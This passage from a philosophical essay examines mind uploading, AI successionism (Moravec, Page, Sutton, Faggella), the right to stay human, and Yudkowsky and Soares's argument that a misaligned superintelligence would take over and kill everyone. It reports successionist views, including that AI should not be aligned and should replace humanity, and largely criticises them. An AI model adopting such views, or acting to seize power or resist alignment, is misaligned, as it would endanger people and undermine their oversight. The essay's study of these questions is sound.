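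Now suppose the doctors keep every piece they remove and put the pieces back together at the end. The rebuilt brain wakes up in a new body and also says it is Dave. If it is right, the replacement slowly took Dave apart and built a copy of him, rather than moving him.

Chalmers's supporters can reply that the machine, unlike the rebuilt brain, has had an unbroken mental life. This difference is real, and a good reason to prefer Moravec's gradual replacement of the brain to slicing and scanning it. But dreamless sleep and general anaesthesia also interrupt mental life, and we don't think they kill anyone, so it is hard to believe that continuity alone determines whether a person survives.

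On the organism view, Moravec's patient instead dies at the end, when the surgeon lifts out its hand and the body goes into spasms. Until then, she may be an animal with an artificial brain, much as someone with an artificial heart is still an animal.

Derek Parfit argued that if someone in the future will have your memories, character and plans, that is about as good as surviving, even if that person isn't strictly you. This would make uploading attractive on almost any theory of what a person is. His argument will not satisfy people who want to go on living themselves rather than have somebody else continue their plans.

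### If everyone uploads

If persons are organisms and everyone on Earth chooses to upload by the destructive method, all eight billion people die, though they expected to wake up in a computer. The uploads that wake up are not those people, but each remembers lying down a moment earlier.

If uploading killed patients and replaced them with copies that believed they were the patients, nobody would discover the mistake. Doctors can find out that a medicine kills people because they see the patients die, but every upload would report that the procedure had gone well. The first uploads would sincerely reassure their families, who would then be more willing to follow. No experiment would help, because an upload that really was the patient would give exactly the same answers as one that only believed it was. If everyone uploaded, everyone would die from a procedure they had consented to, even though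 nobody had wanted to die.

Consciousness raises the same problem, because an upload might behave just like the person it came from and feel nothing. Chalmers argues against this with another case of gradual replacement. If silicon can't support consciousness, Dave's experience must either vanish suddenly when the doctors swap a particular neuron or fade over the months. A sudden loss from so small a change would be strange. If his experience faded, Dave would still say he saw bright colours, because his circuits produce the same speech as before, even when he saw almost nothing. Chalmers finds it implausible that a sane and attentive person could be so wrong about his own experience, and concludes that it would stay the same.

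People who think consciousness depends on biology or on the physical design of the hardware don't accept this. Pearce thinks digital computers are not conscious. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system's parts physically affect one another, hold that an ordinary computer would feel almost nothing even while running a perfect copy of a human brain. On either view, circuits that no longer feel anything could produce Dave's judgement about his own mind, which is strange but not contradictory.

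Kurzweil concedes that no objective test can establish whether something is conscious. He expects machines to claim to be conscious and people to believe them. He is probably right, because uploads would look and talk like our relatives, but people could still be mistaken.

If everyone uploaded, the result would depend on both questions:

| | Uploads are conscious | Uploads are not conscious |
|---|---|---|
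| A person is a pattern | Everyone survives without a body | The patterns continue, but nobody experiences anything |
| A person is an organism | Everyone is dead, and conscious copies remember their lives | Everyone is dead, and nothing feels anything |

None of the four cases includes biological humans, and the four worlds would look identical to a visitor. The bottom-left case is the least familiar. It is terminal extinction in Torres's sense, and every living person dies, but the copies might have long and happy lives. Someone who cares only about how much happiness the future contains would have little to regret. The cases in the right-hand column would contain no happiness, and the uploads would be like the unconscious successors in Torres's example of normative extinction.

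### Whether uploading presupposes extinction

A brain implant leaves its owner a biological human, so the kind of merging Neuralink and Merge Labs are working on doesn't require extinction in any sense. In Kurzweil's later stages, however, the brain eventually becomes dispensable.

Uploading entails human extinction by definition only if the plan is for everyone to give up their bodies. One person could upload and become posthuman while eight billion others remained biological, so extinction isn't an unavoidable effect of the technology either. If people uploaded only at the end of their natural lives and continued to have children, the human population would depend on the birth rate, as it does now. Biological humans would disappear if everyone uploaded early and nobody had children, or if those who declined to upload later died out.

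It is harder to say whether extinction is an aim. Torres writes that most people who want posthumanity to take over want the posthumans to be "extensions of us", but still counts them as pro-extinctionists. As a claim about the species, the label is accurate for anyone who wants there to be no more human bodies. Kurzweil, however, wants people to live much longer, and he would deny that leaving a body behind means losing a person. If persons are organisms, what he hopes for would kill everyone, although he isn't hoping for anyone to die. Similarly, Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but didn't want to marry his mother, because he didn't know she was the same woman. Unlike Oedipus, Kurzweil might have no way to discover his mistake.

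People who support universal uploading while admitting that they may be wrong about identity or consciousness can be said to accept a risk of extinction. For one consenting adult, this is like agreeing to risky surgery, and a dying patient has little to lose. For a whole population, the risk is all or nothing, because destructive uploading either preserves people in general or kills them all. An operation that killed one patient in a hundred would kill 80 million out of 8 billion people. If uploading had a one in a hundred chance of being fatal, the expected number of deaths would be the same, but the actual number would be either zero or 8 billion.

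## Machines as humanity's heirs

Kurzweil hopes that people who upload will still be themselves afterwards. Nobody can hope that about machines that engineers build from scratch, because those machines were never people. If they took over the world and humanity died out, no human being would have survived on any theory of personal identity. Some researchers and executives accept this outcome, and a few look forward to it. AI successionism is the view that machines should inherit the world from humanity, even if humans die out. (Torres thinks the label misleads, because it leaves out people who want transformed humans to take over instead.)

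### Moravec's genetic takeover

Hans Moravec, who imagined the robot surgeon in *Mind Children*, expected most of the future to belong to machines that had not begun as human minds. He borrowed the phrase "genetic takeover" from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that the first living things were clay crystals. In his account, a growing crystal copied the pattern of defects in its layers. Some crystals did better by using carbon compounds as scaffolding, and eventually those compounds copied themselves so well that they no longer needed the clay.

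Moravec thought that something similar was happening again:

1. For billions of years, DNA carried nearly everything that living things passed on to their offspring.
2. Humans began to pass on culture as well, through speech and later through writing. A human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, roughly as much as a thousand long novels, so any large library contains far more.
3. Culture still depends on people, who have to read the books and run the factories. Once machines can do this work and design their own successors, culture will no longer need human bodies.

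Moravec wrote in a 1989 article, quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, that he "cheerfully concludes" that humanity has entered its final hundred years. He could be cheerful because he regarded the machines as our children. Parents don't usually think they have failed if their children outlive them. In a passage quoted in Wright's *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* (2026), Moravec looked forward to machines "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants".

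The history of inheritance gives Moravec less support than he thought. When culture began to carry more information than DNA, it made people much more numerous, so the world now contains far more human DNA than it did before anyone could write. Cairns-Smith's clay hypothesis offers the only case in which a new carrier of heredity completely displaced an old one, and chemists have found little evidence for it. Machines might still displace us if they competed with us for land and energy and won.

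### De Garis's war

Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher, agreed with Moravec about where the technology was heading but thought people would fight over it first. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", artificial intellects vastly more capable than people. "Cosmists" would want to build them because they would consider creating godlike minds the greatest thing humans could do. "Terrans" would want to stop the Cosmists because an artilect might exterminate humanity as casually as people swat mosquitoes. A third group, the "Cyborgists", would try to become artilects themselves.

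De Garis expected a war because neither side could safely wait or compromise. Terrans would know that nobody could stop an artilect once it existed, so they would have to attack before the Cosmists finished building one. Cosmists would expect the attack and arm themselves. With late twenty-first-century weapons, he thought, the war would kill billions of people, possibly most of humanity, before any artilect existed. He leaned towards the Cosmists but admitted he was torn.

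Torres (2026) raises a similar worry in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* about more recent plans for a world run by AI. Torres writes that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want a superintelligence to take over, and that advocates have not thought hard about how the transition would go. Torres offers this as a scenario and personally supports only debate and persuasion.

De Garis's forecast depends on people being able to see the decisive moment coming. AI has reached most people as a series of useful products, so Terrans might never find an obvious time to start a war. They would also have to fight the companies and governments that supply their own software.

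### Page's charge of speciesism

In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, argued with Elon Musk about the dangers of AI. Musk wanted safeguards for humanity. Page thought this treated some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon, and he called Musk a "speciesist". Page has not published his side of the argument, but the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard it, summarised it in his book *Life 3.0*. According to the summary, which Truthdig quotes, Page sees digital life as "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and thinks the outcome will almost certainly be good if we let digital minds be free.

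Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 in the debate about animals, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous by arguing that equal interests deserve equal weight, whatever the species of the being that has them. If a machine could suffer, under Singer's principle it would be wrong to ignore its suffering just because of what it was made of. Page is right about this, and anyone who says that only humans can ever matter needs to justify that claim.

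But the principle of equal consideration also protects people. Singer's main example was that a pig's pain matters as much as a similar pain in a human, even though the pig is less intelligent. It would be strange to invoke Singer and then conclude that human interests matter less because machines are more intelligent. Equal consideration would give conscious machines a share of the world alongside humans.

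Intelligence does not give anyone a right to rule. No country lets its cleverest citizens govern the rest without their consent. We let doctors and pilots make decisions for us because they are good at particular tasks, but we can usually refuse treatment or stay off the plane. A successionist might answer that differences between people are tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence, and that humans rule other animals without asking them. This is true, but many opponents of speciesism think that humans treat animals terribly. If they are right, machines that treated us the same way would also be doing wrong. If our treatment of animals is acceptable, it must be because humans have a higher moral status than animals. A successionist would then have to show that machines have a higher moral status than humans, which is much harder than showing that they are more intelligent.

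Some successionists predict that AIs could become our moral superiors. In a definition that Torres quotes, the journalist Sigal Samuel wrote in Vox that successionists think it wrong to keep the machines down, or even to align them with human values. (Aligning an AI system means making it pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend.) A machine built in 1750 to share its makers' values might have defended slavery forever. But leaving a machine unaligned would not make it morally better. If a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, few of the possible goals would be admirable, and someone would have to work hard to produce a machine that cared about morality at all.

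The philosopher Derek Shiller argues for replacing humans without claiming that anyone has a right to rule. In the passage that Truthdig quotes, he says that we may soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever traits we choose, and that we should then "engineer our extinction" so that they can have the planet's resources. Rueda's utilitarian argument for self-extinction lacked a reason why humans and posthumans couldn't both exist, and Shiller supplies one. If the land and energy that support one person could instead support ten artificial minds, each with a life twice as good, then the resources used by each human life could produce twenty times as much well-being as that life contains.

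Shiller's calculation holds only if Earth's resources limit the machines. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Machines that could live in space could use almost all the rest, so they would lose practically nothing by leaving the planet to us. If the machines were confined to Earth, his argument would hold for anyone who cares only about total well-being, but few people do. Most think it is worse to take something from a person who exists than to fail to create another who would have enjoyed it more.

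Some philosophers also reject the idea that we should judge humanity's survival impartially. Bernard Williams argued that loyalty to humanity is not a prejudice like racism. A mother who rescues her own child from a fire isn't claiming that her child is objectively more valuable than the neighbor's. Similarly, people can want humanity to continue without believing that humans are the best possible beings.

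### Sutton's four premises

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. He has said that succession to AI is inevitable and that "we should not resist" it, even though the machines might "displace us from existence", in words that Truthdig quotes. He set out his reasons in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025:

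1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass either to AI or to humans whom AI has augmented.

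The premises about research are plausible, given how far AI has already come. The premise about disagreement is weaker, because people can agree not to build one thing without agreeing on how to run the world. Governments that agreed about little else phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Superintelligence would be harder to give up, since it could bring its owners enormous wealth and military power. Wright reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the leading AI companies to slow down, Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call, and President Trump dismissed it as a conspiracy to benefit China.

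The premise that greater intelligence brings greater power fits the history of humans and chimpanzees better than the history of humans alone. The most intelligent people rarely become the richest or most powerful, partly because many of them want other things. Whether a superintelligence gained power would likewise depend on its goals and on what its makers allowed it to do.

Even if all four premises are true, they do not imply human extinction. Humans could lose power and go on living, as chimpanzees have, and Sutton explicitly allows for augmented humans in charge. Nor is the inevitability of succession a reason to approve of it. Everyone will die eventually, yet we prosecute murderers and pay for hospitals. If succession were certain, trying to prevent it would be futile, but it could still be a disaster, and people could still influence when it happened, what kind of machines took over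 and how those machines treated everyone else.

Sutton acknowledged to Patel that the outcome could be good or bad, but he has separate reasons for welcoming it. He regards the arrival of designed minds as one of the great transitions in the history of the universe, after stars, planets and life, and he thinks people should be proud to bring it about. He adds that we can choose whether to see the machines as our offspring or as strangers. But calling them our offspring would not make them behave lovingly toward us.

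Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about. The statistician Olle Häggström, who published an essay in 2026 on people who welcome the end of humanity, has pointed out that our ability to decide together not to build a dangerous AI depends partly on whether we believe we can. An engineer who thinks somebody else will build it anyway has little reason to hold back, and each engineer who carries on makes the others more certain that it will be built.

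### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs the research company Emerj, thinks it could be good for machines to replace us, but only if they are the right machines. He defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He bases this on "potentia", a term he takes from Spinoza and uses for all the powers that let a living thing persist and act.

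Faggella's argument starts from the history of life. The first cells could do very little. Their descendants acquired sight, then emotions, and eventually music and mathematics, none of which an earlier creature could have imagined. Everything we value appeared as these powers grew, and nothing suggests that the growth has to end with us. He therefore thinks we should protect the growth of life's powers more than any particular species. He compares life to a flame and a species to a torch that only carries it for a while. Shapiro, who used to believe something similar, says in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) that Faggella thinks we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

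In a conversation that NonZero Newsletter (2026) published, Faggella discussed "two traits of a worthy successor". In his own writing, the two traits are:

- **Consciousness:** the machine has experiences of its own, preferably richer than ours.
- **Autopoiesis**, or self-creation: the machine keeps developing new powers and new ways to adapt.

Faggella would consider a machine an unworthy successor to humanity if it felt nothing, however brilliant it was, or if it stayed in unchanging bliss forever. He fears that companies racing one another will build an unworthy successor, so he wants countries to cooperate to slow the race. His immediate policy is close to that of people who want no successor at all.

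Faggella's conditions don't cover how the successor treats others. A machine could be conscious and endlessly inventive and still be a torturer. The history of life doesn't show that growing powers are good in themselves either. That growth also produced the capacity to suffer and the ability to build nuclear weapons, and we value some of its results while regretting others.

A successionist can reject the idea that more is always better. A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* accepts that nobody should maximise a single quantity such as complexity, because the maximum might turn out to be a uniform cloud of gas. The commenter argues that replacing every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, an AI model that Anthropic released in 2024, would be succession without maximising anything. But the commenter also would not want an imagined forest, even one better than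 the natural ones, to replace all the forests on Earth, because variety has value too. The same reasoning suggests keeping some humans.

### Humans as midwives

The belief that humanity exists to bring about something greater has a long religious history. Dorobantu (2021), in *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*, calls the secular version the "midwife proposal" and attributes it to Ray Kurzweil and James Lovelock. Kurzweil thinks the universe is destined to become saturated with intelligence. Lovelock, best known for the idea that the Earth regulates itself like an organism, divided the Earth's history into three stages. Plants began to capture sunlight, steam engines turned stored sunlight into useful work, and intelligent machines will turn sunlight into information. In his view, these machines would think roughly 10,000 times faster than people, so we would seem to them much as plants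 seem to us.

Dorobantu, a theologian, doubts that the universe exists to produce intelligence. If it did, then after nearly 14 billion years we would expect to see other civilisations, or their machines, spreading through space. Kurzweil answers that we must be the first, and concedes that this is very improbable. Dorobantu thinks it more likely that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would make it unlikely to be the universe's purpose.

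He also thinks the proposal is morally dangerous. If filling the universe with intelligence were the ultimate goal, a person's life might matter only as far as it served that goal, and refusing augmentation might count as wrongdoing. He adds that neither Kurzweil nor Lovelock intends this.

Successionists could reply that they don't need a cosmic purpose. Somebody can think that the universe would be better with more minds in it without thinking that its purpose is to produce them. That answers the point about empty space, but it reduces succession to what certain people want, and they can't cite evolution as a reason for everyone else to give way.

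Dorobantu's most important objection is that machines might outperform us at everything and feel nothing, in which case filling the universe with them would benefit nobody. He argues that the midwife proposal implicitly assumes the machines will be conscious, though nobody knows whether a machine can be. This objection doesn't depend on his religious views, unlike his further claim that humans are already "in a way enough" because they bear the image of God.

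Faggella openly assumes that humanity's machine heirs would be conscious, since consciousness is one of his conditions. This would be hard to check, because a machine that had learned to talk from human writing would probably say it was conscious whether or not it was. If people handed over the world to unconscious machines and died out, everything of value would be lost, and no one would be left to notice. If they waited and the machines turned out to be conscious, the succession would only be delayed. People might mistreat billions of conscious machines in the meantime, but they could make amends for that, whereas their own extinction would be irreversible.

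### What the heirs would owe the living

Children usually inherit after their parents die, and the law forbids them to hasten the death. Moravec expected the machines to work for us for a while, then leave to seek their own fortunes while we, their aged parents, quietly faded away. He doesn't explain why humans would fade away if they were still healthy and having children.

Lovelock thought the machines would keep us because they would need living things to cool the planet as the Sun grew hotter. Dorobantu replies that the Sun won't overheat the Earth for hundreds of millions of years, and that a superintelligence could surely find a better way to cool it. The superintelligence could also keep every species except ours, which has warmed the planet more than any other species has. Anyone whose survival depends on being useful to a superintelligence is in a weak position, since it will keep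 finding better tools.

Successionists could say instead that the machines would spare us because it would be wrong not to. That is a better answer, but it makes replacement hard to justify. Machines with good morals would replace us only if we agreed, and any that took the world without our agreement would not deserve to inherit it.

Faggella's plan requires us to tell worthy successors from unworthy ones. A successionist might object that a superior being's morality could be as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a dog's, so it might have excellent reasons for removing us that we couldn't follow. That may be true, but if we can't understand its morality, we can't tell a worthy successor from an unworthy one that justifies itself convincingly. Rueda found the same problem with designing biological posthumans for a good that we can't yet recognise.

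People would also have obligations to the machines. Sutton has asked why we would want greater beings to be subservient to us, and if the machines were conscious, keeping them as property would be hard to defend. But people could free the machines without dying to make room for them. People could also hand over power and go on living. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that an AI developer described this outcome as much better than everyone's death.

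The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça avoid most of these problems because they want machine heirs only if humans are going to die out anyway. They hold that humanity has intrinsic value and that we should try to preserve it. But if climate change or an incurable virus made extinction unavoidable, they think leaving behind an AI that could carry on what was valuable in human life would be better than leaving nothing. In Torres's terms, this would be terminal extinction without final extinction. Their paper *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024) defends the proposal against criticism from the bioethicist Walter Glannon.

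If humanity were facing extinction, it seems right to want machines to carry on its work, just as someone dying childless may reasonably want a stranger to continue hers without wanting to die. But people would have to build these heirs before the catastrophe, while billions of humans were still alive, and a machine capable of running a civilisation by itself might cause the catastrophe it was supposed to outlast. The plan makes sense only if the machines are less dangerous than the disaster they are meant to survive.

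### How far the view has spread

In the AI industry, successionism overlaps with "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible. Truthdig reports that its leading figure, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, has confirmed that e/acc's goal of preserving consciousness does not require the consciousness to be human. But another supporter, the investor Garry Tan, has said that e/acc does not mean replacing humans with robots. Truthdig suggests that such denials might be marketing. They might also be sincere, since a slogan about technology can attract people who have never considered whether humanity should survive.

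Counting arguments gives a rough idea of how common the view is among prominent people. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about the risks of AI between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models independently broke each guest's statements into reasoning chains, each made up of a conclusion and its supporting premises, and a third model combined their results. Human reviewers checked 200 chains and had no reservations about 196. The models then grouped chains that relied on the same causal story. Several of these stories, all from the debate about existential risk, involve succession:

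| Argument | Filed as | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes humans obsolete and becomes the successor species | pessimistic | 7 | 6 |
| AI carries life from Earth into space, even if biological humans die | optimistic | 4 | 4 |
| Futures with people, machines or hybrids are not inherently threatening | optimistic | 3 | 3 |
| Machines outlast fragile humans over cosmic time | pessimistic | 2 | 2 |
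| Competition favours AI, which displaces humans | pessimistic | 2 | 1 |
| Extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by a biological disaster | optimistic | 1 | 1 |

The most common succession argument is therefore a warning, and it accounts for only 7 of about 115 pessimistic chains. The guest who came closest to welcoming replacement thought extinction by AI would be less bad than the alternative. The four who took comfort in machines carrying life into space sound more like Lavazza and Vilaça, because they were thinking about what might be left if humans died out.

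These numbers are small, and the grouping is less reliable than the extraction. Both models independently proposed only about three-quarters of the causal stories about existential risk. Fridman also chooses his guests, and people who want humanity to die out may not say so on a popular podcast. Still, Koçak and colleagues found that guests who disagreed about existential risk mostly disagreed about what AI would do and why. Differences over values made up about 11 per cent of the underlying disagreements, so guests probably rarely argued openly about whether human extinction would be bad.

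The wider public seems unenthusiastic even about futures that AI developers consider good. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia, and that respondents did not see these visions as positive.

Jan Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests why successionism might appeal to people who build AI. They want to think of themselves as good, but they know their work might be extremely dangerous. Successionism relieves this tension because it implies that they are on the right side of history and that the future will be good. The essay notes that people more often find relief in other justifications, such as that it is better for the good guys to build AI first. A comforting belief can still be true, so the arguments for successionism need to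 be answered separately.

Elon Musk's position has been the most disputed. In August 2014, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he wrote that he hoped humans were not just a biological bootloader (a bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software). *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* quotes a later post in which he said it "increasingly appears" that they are. On 5 October 2026, he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

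Torres reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus took this to mean Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI said Musk now claimed we were building a successor species. Musk's other statements suggest otherwise. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that he continued to warn about the risks of AI. In a collection of his remarks on organism.earth, he calls humans a bootloader and then says the best outcome would be to merge with AI. He has also predicted that AI "will care about increasing the birth rate and extending humanity to the stars", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Wants to Turn AI Into a Cosmic Religion*.

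Musk doesn't say in the October post that humans should disappear, and the bootloader metaphor doesn't settle whether they should. A bootloader stops running once the main software has started, but it normally stays on the computer because it is needed for the next startup. Musk's critics should worry that his condition for humanity's success could be met even if no humans were still alive.

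## The promise that people may stay as they are

Unlike Musk, most transhumanists say outright that anyone who wants to stay human should be able to. Some rely on a right to refuse enhancement, and others rely on a superintelligence that would look after people. Either way, a posthuman future need not kill anyone against their will, though it might still end the species.

### The right to decline

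*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 2009) sets out the movement's principles in eight points. Twenty-two authors drafted it in 1998, and the board of Humanity+ adopted it in March 2009. It asks policymakers to respect individual rights and consider future generations, and calls for urgent work to reduce existential risks. It also advocates the well-being of all sentient beings, including humans, animals and any future artificial minds. None of this supports anyone who wants humans to go extinct. The declaration favours "wide personal choice" over how people live, but all its examples are techniques that someone might want to use, and it doesn't mention people who want none of them.

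In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) writes that transhumanists want a world in which people "may choose to remain unenhanced" and others respect that choice. The later edition, *What is Transhumanism?*, adds that an ideal society might let people form secluded communities to follow traditional ways of life.

It also addresses the fear that posthumans would attack everyone else. It points out that modern societies already contain people of very unequal strength and intelligence, and that laws protect the weak from the strong. The tallest 90 per cent of people could band together and enslave the shortest tenth, but they don't. The text predicts a continuum of differently enhanced people, overlapping with the unenhanced, rather than two hostile species. The comparison with height is reasonable as long as abilities overlap, but it offers little reassurance about a being that could take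 over the planet by itself, a danger the text treats separately.

Anders Sandberg, who helped write both documents, offers a philosophical basis for the right to decline. In a 2001 talk, *Morphological Freedom*, he defends a right to modify oneself, which he derives from the rights to life and to one's own body. It is a negative right, so if he wants green skin, to use his example, other people must not interfere but need not help.

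Morphological freedom also includes the right to leave one's body unchanged. In a mailing-list message, Sandberg (2001) agreed that a "right to remain handicapped" was important, and complained that some self-professed transhumanists had angered disabled people by not accepting it. The New Atlantis quotes him as saying it is "never acceptable to overrule" morphological freedom, whatever the social circumstances.

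On this view, a government may not force an upgrade on anybody, but morphological freedom belongs to individuals, not to the species. If everyone else chose to stop being human, the last human would have no grounds for complaint against them. Nor would anyone have a duty to keep running the hospitals and schools that unmodified people need.

### The arithmetic of opting out

A right to stay human keeps humans in existence only if enough people use it and have children who use it too. The size of the next generation is

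next generation = this generation · f · r

Here f is the number of children per adult who survive to adulthood, and r is the share of those children who remain biological humans. The biological human population holds steady if f · r equals 1 and shrinks if f · r is less than 1.

Suppose that in each generation nine in ten people convert to some posthuman form, and the rest have just enough children to replace themselves. A population of ten billion humans would fall to one billion after one generation, 100 million after two, and one person after ten, which is three centuries at 30 years to a generation. Nobody has to use force or want this result. Everyone who converts might prefer a world with some humans in it and assume that enough other people will stay human.

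Suppose that one person in a thousand belongs to a community that has two children per adult, 80 per cent of whom stay in it. Its f · r is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so it grows by 60 per cent each generation while the rest of the population shrinks.

| Generation | Everyone else | The community | All biological humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9.99 billion | 10 million | 10 billion |
| 1 | 999 million | 16 million | 1.015 billion |
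| 2 | 100 million | 26 million | 126 million |
| 3 | 10 million | 41 million | 51 million |
| 5 | 100,000 | 105 million | 105 million |
| 10 | 1 | 1.1 billion | 1.1 billion |

With enough land and food, the community would pass ten billion by the fifteenth generation, though a demographer who looked only at the first two generations would probably forecast extinction.

Both kinds of group have existed. The Amish in North America have large families, keep most of their children in the church and have doubled in number about every 20 years. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, depended on converts and orphans and have almost disappeared, although nobody forced members to leave.

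Very high retention can't make up for very low fertility. *What is Transhumanism?* notes that couples in technologically advanced countries often have too few children to replace themselves. At 1.5 surviving children per couple, f is 0.75, and the population shrinks by a quarter each generation even if nobody converts. A couple would need 2.5 surviving children to replace themselves at 80 per cent retention but 20 at 10 per cent, so even very high fertility can't make up for very low retention.

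The same writers observe that, because nothing travels faster than light, the resources a civilisation can reach can grow no faster than the cube of time, whereas its population can grow exponentially. They conclude that in the long run only some limit on births can keep average incomes rising. The form of that limit would matter a great deal to people who stay human. If every couple could have only two children and a fifth of the children converted, the community would shrink by a fifth each generation. If the limit applied to the community's total size, couples could go on having 2.5 children, because the conversions would offset the extra births.

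Nobody knows what share of children would stay in a secluded community of unmodified humans, and it is hard to keep that share high while respecting free choice. Children can't choose whether their parents edit their genes, and they can't sensibly decide whether to leave the community unless they know what is outside it. *What is Transhumanism?* calls for protection for vulnerable people inside such communities and stresses that choices should be informed. A community that kept 80 per cent of its children by hiding the alternatives would fail that test, while one that sent every teenager to live among posthumans for a year would pass but might keep far fewer.

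### A machine that protects people

A superintelligence might be strong enough to ignore any law, so some advocates want a machine that would protect people of its own accord. *What is Transhumanism?* says that its builders should make friendliness to humans its top goal. It also says that before switching the machine on, they should have to make a strong case that doing so is safer than the alternatives. The idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was calling such a machine "friendly AI" by 2001.

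Friendliness is hard to specify. A machine that did whatever people asked would carry out their mistakes, and a machine with a fixed list of values would preserve the errors of whoever wrote the list. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" instead. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and then act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky wanted blocking an action to require less agreement than taking one, which would give some protection to a minority who chose to stay human.

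Some cases would still be difficult. Suppose a farmer refuses a brain upgrade, but the machine predicts that she would accept if she understood it better. Her present wish then conflicts with her extrapolated wish. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the outcome depends on what her better-informed self would want the machine to do about the conflict. That self might well want her to decide in her own time, but nobody can know this before running the extrapolation.

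For people like her to stay human, a friendly machine would have to stop posthumans and rival machines from harming them, and reserve enough land and energy for them and their children. It would also have to avoid talking them out of being human, since a mind that persuasive could convince a whole village to give it up without breaking any rule about consent. This would take only a small share of the resources of a machine that could use the sunlight that misses the Earth.

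The protection would have to survive every change the machine made to itself. Torres doubts that it could in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, and quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares the search for a "perpetual safety device" to the search for perpetual motion. The comparison is too strong, because a law of physics rules out perpetual motion and no known law rules out lasting safety. But Yampolskiy is right that small risks add up. If each new version has a 1 per cent chance of turning against people, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of a hundred versions will. If the risk instead starts at 1 per cent and halves with each version, the total stays below 2 per cent. So a friendly machine would have to get better at staying friendly as it improved.

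### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die

Yudkowsky no longer thinks that anyone is close to building such a machine. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI with him, argue that a superintelligence built by anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Engineers don't write an AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and they don't understand what the numbers do.
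2. Good behaviour in training doesn't determine what the system will pursue later. Evolution selected our ancestors for having offspring, but it produced people who like ice cream and use contraception.
3. A superintelligence with strange goals would have better uses for the Earth's matter and energy than keeping us alive, and we could not stop it.
4. People would get only one attempt. They can learn from failures in weaker systems, but the first failure in a system able to kill everyone would also be the last.

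The second step is a good reason not to assume that training produces the goals engineers want. It is weaker evidence that the goals it does produce would leave out people altogether. Evolution failed to make us maximise our offspring, but most parents love the children they have. Unlike evolution, developers can also inspect a system and retrain it, although this helps only if they recognise the problem in time.

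The third step requires that the machine care almost nothing about people, since a machine with even a slight regard for them could spare them using few of its resources. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calls it "far from certain" that everyone would die if somebody deployed a misaligned superintelligence. That is fair, but the machine might care slightly about people without caring about what they want, just as people are fond of dogs but have bred some into shapes that can hardly breathe.

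Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure it needs, and research into better algorithms. Bostrom reports that they also suggest using genetic engineering to create a team of geniuses who could help the world through the transition. They treat extinction as the result of a failed transition, so they do not disagree in principle with those who promise that people may stay as they are.

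### Torres's objection

Torres thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's book hides their real aims. According to Truthdig, the book's title should say that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence soon, because the two hope that people will build one later. Torres quotes a 2024 report in which MIRI says that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic, and that humanity should build them, but "only once we know how to do so safely".

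Bostrom also thinks the pair want superintelligence eventually. But Torres exaggerates when writing that they want it as soon as possible. The treaty they propose has no end date, and Bostrom presumes they have a very long delay in mind.

Torres's more serious charge is that they oppose only final extinction, and would be content for Homo sapiens to die out as long as the right successors took over. The evidence comes mainly from things Yudkowsky has said in conversation:

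- He told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that being replaced by a better organism didn't worry him. He was "concerned that the organism won't be better".
- He told Daniel Faggella that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable one, to get superintelligences that cared about one another and had fun. He added that this is not the choice we face.
- He questioned whether it would be ethical to have human children once people could have transhuman ones, and compared it to deliberately having a disabled child. He did see the case for letting an existing person take eternal youth and refuse brain upgrades.
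- He wondered aloud whether people might be sentimental enough to "clear all the humans off the Earth" and keep the planet as a park.

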